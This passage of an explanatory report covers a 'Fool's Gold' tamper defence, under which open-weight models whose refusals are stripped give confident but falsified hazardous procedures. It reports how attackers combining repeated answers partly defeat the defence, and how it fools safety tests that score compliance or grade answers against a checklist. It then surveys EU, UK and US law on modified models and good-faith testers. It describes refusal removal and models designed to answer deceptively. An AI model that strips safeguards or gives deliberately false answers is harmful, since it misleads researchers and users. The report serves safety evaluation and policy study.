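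The false answers didn't reliably stop persistent attackers. An attacker who asked many times and combined the answers could reconstruct a usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested prompts on one Qwen model and 62.5% on another. Attackers who could add correct information from other sources undid much of the defence.

The defence could fool an honest researcher as easily as an attacker. If a tester removed a defended model's refusals and measured its safety gap with Dombrowski and colleagues' method, which multiplies accuracy by compliance, the score would be about the same as for an undefended model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics doesn't fall, because the defence leaves the knowledge in place, and software that checks for compliance counts nearly every answer as a success. The tester would not learn that half or more of the answers were wrong. Russinovich found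 the same weakness in a published test that scores dangerous answers against a checklist. He falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost a point.

If she had experts check whether the answers were correct, she could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model didn't know the subject.

The effect also extends beyond the training subjects, chemistry and biology. When Russinovich gave one tampered model 200 requests about other kinds of harm, 84% of the answers had fatal flaws by his corrected measure, compared with 21% without the defence. Answers to requests involving persuasion changed little, apparently because they contain no procedure to falsify. The psychologist's scenes about retaliation might be unaffected, but she would have to check them against the original.

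Defending a model against tampering may also make it slightly less accurate for people who never tamper with it. Russinovich asked seven defended models for details of harmless laboratory procedures. Without any tampering, the models gave the right value about 1 percentage point less often, on average, than before they were defended. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, gave a specific wrong value about 5 points more often, and such an error could waste a week of a biologist's work.

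**False answers can be more dangerous than the truth.** In the audit described in the previous section, this was true of 6.9% of the defended models' answers, compared with 1.3% of ordinary wrong answers. Russinovich hadn't solved this problem.

He says a release would need a notice warning that tampered copies may confidently state falsehoods. The notice wouldn't defeat the purpose, because an attacker who read it still wouldn't know which answers were wrong. But people who upload edited copies can leave it out, and people who merge models often obscure which models they used. A researcher could download a merged model and get the false answers without having seen the warning. Hosts could reduce this risk by requiring uploaders to list the original models.

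Developers who want outsiders to study their models should choose ordinary resistance over the Fool's Gold defence, which gives testers answers that they may mistake for real ones and publish. When ordinary resistance holds, testers see a refusal and know that they have no answer.

### What the law protects and what it restricts

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to meet duties such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, with duties limited to the modification. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

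Removing refusals takes far less computing than that. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token of training text, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, so a third is about 2.4 × 10²³. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than seven years to do that many, while an edit to a model this small can take minutes. The Commission could still argue that an edit changed a powerful model's systemic risk, because the computing test is only indicative.

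In practice, the rule does little to limit the distribution of modified models, and it doesn't give researchers a right to obtain them. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which spares laboratories the paperwork, but a researcher who also releases her copy publicly can't count on that exemption.

In the UK, making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime even if a computer generated them, so anyone who tests whether a model will produce them risks committing the offence. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise testers to check a model's safeguards before release. These testers could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images. The bill also included an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools built or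 adapted to generate these images.

This approach protects research by the testers whom ministers authorise, and the offence limits distribution of tools made for one purpose. The offence doesn't cover a general-purpose language model that has merely lost its refusals. The approach also doesn't help a university researcher who has no authorisation, or the psychologist, whose work has nothing to do with such images.

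**The United States only partly protects good-faith testing.** Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing her account. It is also unclear whether the policy covers testing a chatbot for bias or cruelty, which may not count as security research.

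In 2024, researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one, mainly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from that law. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has less to fear from either law, since she isn't breaking into anything. These measures therefore give some protection to research on commercial services but don't limit the distribution of modified models.

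No bill aimed at modified models appears to have followed the demonstration to House members in April 2026, though one could easily go unnoticed among the thousands introduced in each Congress. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. The order may help officials learn more about new models, but it does not protect outside researchers or restrict what people do with the weights after publication.

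If Congress restricts modified models, it could learn from Britain, which wrote permission for testers into the same bill as the ban. A ban alone would stop the psychologist, who follows the law and publishes under her own name, more reliably than it would stop a fraudster. Congress would still have to decide who can grant permission. If only large companies and established charities qualify for permission, the independent researchers who found many of the problems in this field would have to work without it.
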